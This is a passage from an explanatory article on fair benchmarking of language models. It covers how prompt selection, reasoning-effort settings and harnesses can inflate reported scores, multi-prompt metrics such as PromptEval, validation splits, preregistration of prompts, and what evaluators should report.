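Kostiuk and Enevoldsen did a larger version of this check on six embedding models and 11 datasets. They checked by hand that the roughly 40 prompts for each dataset were coherent and relevant, ran every model on all of them, and looked at where each model's published leaderboard score fell among the results.

Most of the models had published scores above their own median across prompts. On a single dataset this is weak evidence of prompt selection, since half of all reasonable prompts score above the median, but a pattern across datasets is stronger evidence. If a developer had picked prompts at random, nine or more of 11 scores would be above the median only about 3% of the time, assuming that the datasets are independent. Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that anyone searched for good prompts, because a model can also do well on a prompt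 that its developers used in training.

Some published scores were too low. On three datasets, the three BGE models had leaderboard scores near the bottom of their distributions, and a few were far below nearly all the other scores. A poor default prompt for one model makes its rival look better even if the rival's developers did no tuning.

Bge-large rose from fifth place to third while the other models used their default prompts. When the others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six models could take first place with its own best prompts, including bge-small, which normally came last. Contributors to a public leaderboard can't give rival models bad prompts, because they set prompts only for their own. A company or research group that makes its own comparison table controls all the prompts, so readers have more reason to check it.

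These figures may not carry over to the largest models. The six models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the tests were only in English. The check works for any model that outsiders can run, though 40 runs of a large benchmark can be expensive.

### Reasoning effort and harnesses in recent launches

The labels on scores have changed since 2023. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, and the user sets how much, on a scale with levels such as medium, high and max. This reasoning effort is today's version of the chain-of-thought setting. For tasks that take many steps, such as programming, the score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the results back to it. A reader should look for the reasoning effort and the harness beside each score.

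Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 is a recent example. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable 5.2 ran at "xhigh" effort and Carbon at medium, so some of the eight-point gap between them may come from the effort setting.

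Matching the names of the effort levels would not fully solve this, because each company defines its own scale. Cost per task is a better common measure. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort cost $6.72 per task on this test, while Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, cost $12.82 per task at max effort for nearly the same score.

Developers can also choose the effort level after seeing the scores. Fable 5.2 did worse at max than at xhigh, although max cost $44.70 per task, so the 49.1% is the better of at least two results. On a test of 100 tasks, the best score from three equally good settings is on average about four points too high if the errors are independent. In another case, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, changing the level listed as the model's best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business,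 from max to high. Reporting the best level is reasonable if developers do the same for the other models in the comparison.

Compared models may also be run in different harnesses. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding tool. For an earlier version of the test, hugobowne notes in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% in a harness called Terminus-2, while OpenAI had used a specialized harness for GPT-5.4's 75.1%. OpenAI presumably picked a harness that suited its model, so the difference probably did not help Anthropic.

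Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarizes the Fable 5 system card, reports that Anthropic took its competitors' coding scores from their own publications and did not rerun them. The advantage over testing rivals on default prompts is that each company had the chance to tune its own model, but the models may have run under quite different conditions. Franzen notes that the companies even used different tasks for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test in the Fable 5.2 launch.

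Some scores involve a second model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. When these block a request, an older Claude model can take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an outside evaluation at max effort, reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.02% with this fallback and 79.03% if every task that needed it counts as a failure. The counting rule alone changes the score by six points, which is more than many of the leads in launch tables.

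Unequal conditions can also favour the model being compared against. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed in a minimal, vision-only harness. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even in harnesses with extra tools. Since the older models had more help, the difference in harness can't explain why the new one did better.

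## How to choose prompts for a fair comparison

An evaluator comparing models can give every model the same prompt, average each model's score over many prompts, or search equally hard for a good prompt for each model. The best choice depends on what the comparison is for, but the evaluator should always make it before seeing the scores.

### One prompt for every model

Most public evaluation tools use a shared prompt. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark suite with a public leaderboard, and the EleutherAI evaluation harness, an open-source program, both come with ready-made templates. Using a shared prompt takes little compute, since each model answers each question once, and it lets anyone repeat the run.

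*OLMES* (2024) is a stricter standard, meant mainly for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. It also prescribes the solved examples and the way to compare answer probabilities, so that results from different groups are directly comparable. But it allows one choice per model, in which the evaluator runs each model on two forms of a multiple-choice question and keeps the better score (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). In one form the model picks a letter, and in the other the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Every model gets the same two tries, so the comparison is still matched.

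The main drawback of a shared prompt is that it may happen to suit one model, since formats that work well for one model barely carry over to another. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, give an example from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. Their version of HELM's prompt does not ask for chain-of-thought. OpenAI's o3 Mini reasons before it answers anyway, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as they ran it, does not. With this prompt, o3 Mini led 34.0% to 21.0%. When the prompt asked both models to reason step by step, Claude led 35.3% to 34.2%.

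A shared prompt works better when one model is clearly ahead on a broad benchmark. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average score across all 57 subjects with every template. Within a single subject, however, most models scored about 10 points higher with their best template than with their worst. One prompt is therefore a weak basis for ranking models on a narrow topic or for separating two models with similar scores.

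### The average over many prompts

Running many prompts makes the result depend less on any one of them. Mizrahi and colleagues propose four ways to summarize the scores, each for a different purpose. In the formulas, ε(i) is the model's accuracy with prompt i, and n is the number of prompts.

| Metric | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum performance (MaxP) | highest ε(i) | Choosing a model for one application with a fixed, tuned prompt |
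| Average performance (AvgP) | Σ ε(i) / n | Presenting a new model's general performance |
| Saturation (Sat) | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | Measuring how little a model loses with an ordinary prompt |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | Sat × MaxP | Choosing a model for a platform with many tasks and user-written prompts |

The metrics can lead to very different choices. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place on MaxP with 0.74, but its AvgP was only 0.17. Its saturation is therefore 0.43 and its CPS 0.32. A model with a maximum of 0.70 and an average of 0.60 would rank lower on MaxP but have a CPS of 0.63.

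For a general comparison, the average is the hardest of these to manipulate, because one lucky prompt among 100 barely moves it. But it includes prompts that nobody building an application would keep. It also depends on who chooses the prompts, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how best to choose them. MaxP contains selection noise, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing the winning prompt on new questions.

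Writing the prompts takes little work. Annotators rejected 10 to 16% of Mizrahi and colleagues' machine-written paraphrases, but removing the bad ones hardly changed the rankings. Running 100 prompts on every question, however, takes 100 times as many answers as running one. One shortcut, which Mizrahi and colleagues used for OpenAI's models, is to pick a random prompt for each question. A single pass then needs no more answers than an ordinary run and gives an unbiased estimate of the average across prompts, though they repeated it 20 times for precision.

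Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small share of the answers:

1. Run a sample of all the possible pairs of template and question, spread evenly so that no template or question gets many more runs than another.
2. Fit a model in which the probability of a right answer is σ(θᵢ − βⱼ). Here θᵢ is the quality of template i, βⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability.
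3. Predict the results of the missing pairs and combine them with the real ones into a score for each template.
4. Sort the scores and read off the median or any other quantile.

For example, a template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0, and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2. More elaborate versions estimate θ from the template's text or format, so results for one template also help predict results for similar ones. The formula assumes that a better template is better on every question, which is a simplification.

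On MMLU, testing a model with 100 templates would take about 1.4 million answers. PromptEval gave accurate estimates with about 28,000, the number in two ordinary runs. Extreme quantiles take more answers to estimate than the median. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95% quantile as the score an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5% quantile as the score of a user with no experience. Comparing models at the 95% quantile is close to comparing them on their best prompts, but the result depends less on a single lucky prompt.

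If a language model grades the answers, the grading prompt matters too. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers of four similarly capable models using 100 different prompts, and 36% of the prompts changed the models' ranking.

### An equal search for every model

An average is less useful to someone who will tune the prompt for whichever model they choose. They need to know how the models compare after tuning:

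1. Set aside a validation split.
2. Search for a good prompt for each model, using the same method, the same number of candidates and the same validation questions.
3. Keep the prompt that scores best for each model on the validation split.
4. Run each model once on the test set with its chosen prompt, and report that score.

Tuning each model's prompt with the same search method, on data separate from the test set, lets the rival model benefit from tuning too and keeps selection noise out of the reported scores. It takes more work than using a shared prompt, and the search method can still suit one model better, as Google's CoT@32 rule may have suited Gemini Ultra.

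Official guidance also recommends separate questions for tuning and scoring. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. It describes tuning on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of work.

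These shares can leave too few questions to distinguish models with similar scores. On a benchmark of 500 questions, only 100 to 150 would remain for the final score. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be about 4 points, compared with about 2 for the full set. The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Where a benchmark has separate training questions, an evaluator can tune on those and keep the whole test set for the final score.

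### A worked example with Claude and o3 Mini

Aali and colleagues did this by connecting HELM to DSPy, a program that treats a prompt's instruction and solved examples as settings to optimize. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, with five prompting methods:

- HELM's prompt, without solved examples or chain-of-thought
- Zero-Shot Predict, the same instruction in DSPy's layout
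- Zero-Shot CoT, which adds a request for step-by-step reasoning
- BFRS, which collects examples the model has solved, tries random sets of up to three and keeps the best set
- MIPROv2, which also has a language model propose new instructions and uses earlier results to decide what to try next

BFRS had 16 trials per search and MIPROv2 had 13. Neither used the test questions. With the best method for each model, the average score was 6 percentage points higher than with HELM's prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The small Qwen3 4B gained the most, at 12.6 points, and o3 Mini gained the least, at 2.3. Like o3 Mini, today's leading models reason before they answer, so they may also gain less than the average.

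The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, show how much the pairing of prompts matters.

| Prompts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for both | 76.3% | 77.1% | −0.8 |
| Best for both | 80.6% | 78.4% | +2.2 |
| Best for Claude, default for o3 Mini | 80.6% | 77.1% | +3.5 |
| Default for Claude, best for o3 Mini | 76.3% | 78.4% | −2.1 |

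Either developer could claim a win by tuning the prompt only for its own model. Anthropic could report a lead of 3.5 points, 1.3 of which would come from testing o3 Mini without its better prompt. OpenAI could report a lead of 2.1 points using the same models and questions.

The evidence does not show which model is better. The 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 3.1 points on either side of each score and overlap in all four rows. This overlap does not prove a tie, because both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question test would be more precise.

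The "best" scores also contain some selection noise because they come from picking the best of the five methods by test score, even though the optimizers worked on separate data. If the five methods were equally good and their errors correlated at 0.75, the winner's score would be about 0.8 points too high on these 1,000 questions. The error matters less when both models get the same choice of methods, as in the second row, than when only one does. Choosing the method on the validation split would avoid this problem.

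Comparing the models under one method at a time avoids that choice. o3 Mini led by less than a point under each of the two methods that don't ask for reasoning, while Claude led by 3.5 to 4.5 points under the three that do. Asking for reasoning affected this comparison more than the optimizers did.

Across all models and benchmarks, moving from Zero-Shot Predict to Zero-Shot CoT raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimizers raised it only to 66.3%. The optimizers also added about 1,800 tokens (pieces of text) to HELM's prompt, compared with 164 for Zero-Shot CoT. An evaluator with little money can therefore get most of the benefit by letting every model reason, without searching for better prompts.

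There were exceptions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with Zero-Shot CoT and 78.8% with MIPROv2. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt, 68.5% with Zero-Shot CoT and only 56.5% with MIPROv2. The validation split for that benchmark had only 35 questions, which means a standard error of 8 points at 65% accuracy, so a search can easily pick a bad prompt.

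### Committing to prompts in advance

A validation split works only if the evaluator doesn't use the test set to choose prompts, and readers usually can't check this. To deal with a similar problem, scientists in other fields preregister their studies, publishing the plan before collecting the data. Preregistration is less convincing with language models, because a researcher can secretly run the study on an existing model first and register the plan that worked.

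In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers choose their prompts and settings using current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers then can't tune the prompts on the model they will test, because it isn't available yet.

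They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on two tasks where the right result was known. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen half the time. They counted a configuration as a hack if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points.

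The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second, or about 73% in total. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had worked as hacks on the last model before registration, and six of them failed on the next one, Grok 4.20. A researcher registering on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

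The results for the diary task are less impressive than they look, because each configuration judged only 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so some of the hacks were probably luck and would have tended to disappear on the next model anyway. The test also provides little evidence about prompts carefully designed to work on many models.

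Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for studies that use a language model as a research instrument, where the researcher can switch to a newer model. A model comparison measures the models themselves, but an independent evaluator can still publish the prompts, settings and answer-extraction rule in advance and apply them to each new model. The plan should also define invalid answers and how to handle them. Thomas and colleagues, for example, rerun an invalid answer once and exclude it if it is still invalid.

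Registering prompts before a model's release date offers less protection against tuning by its developers, because they can test the model long before the public can. They would have to register their prompts before they had a working version, or let an outsider run the comparison. A prompt fixed in advance may also suit one model better by chance. Registering a procedure for finding prompts, with the same search budget for every model, would deal with that problem.

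### When the best prompt is the right one

People often defend best-prompt scores by saying that they show what a model can do. This is a good argument when the aim is to estimate an upper limit, as in tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help with a cyberattack only when the prompt is unusually good is still dangerous, because attackers can search for good prompts too. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this kind of search "capability elicitation". Its techniques include prompting a model to break a task into parts and giving it tools such as a command line.

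The International Network similarly says that evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria, but that how far they standardize prompts depends on the aim. A prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

An evaluator can compare a model's best-prompt score with a danger threshold set in advance, with human performance on the same task, or with other models' scores after an equally thorough prompt search. Comparing it with a rival's score on a default prompt sets one model's upper limit against another's ordinary result. The final score should still come from questions that weren't used in the search. Even then, another search could find a better prompt, as Microsoft's did for GPT-4, so the true limit may be higher.

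Official guidance on these questions is recent and voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on benchmark evaluations in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes that draft as preliminary. The International Network built on the draft in a July document, which recommends that evaluators record every prompt change, the reason for it and its effect, including the settings they discarded. The July document does not specify how much prompt search each model should get, so evaluators have to decide this themselves and disclose it.

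### What to report

A reader can judge whether a comparison is fair if the evaluator reports:

- the full prompt for each model, including solved examples, and the rule for extracting and scoring answers
- each model's exact version, reasoning effort, sampling settings and harness
- how many prompts and settings the evaluator tried on each model, and by what method
- which questions the evaluator used to choose the prompts, and how often each model ran on the test set
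- every model's score on the default prompt, next to its score on the tuned one
- the uncertainty of the difference between the models, not only of each score
- the source of any score copied from another publication, and the prompting method behind it
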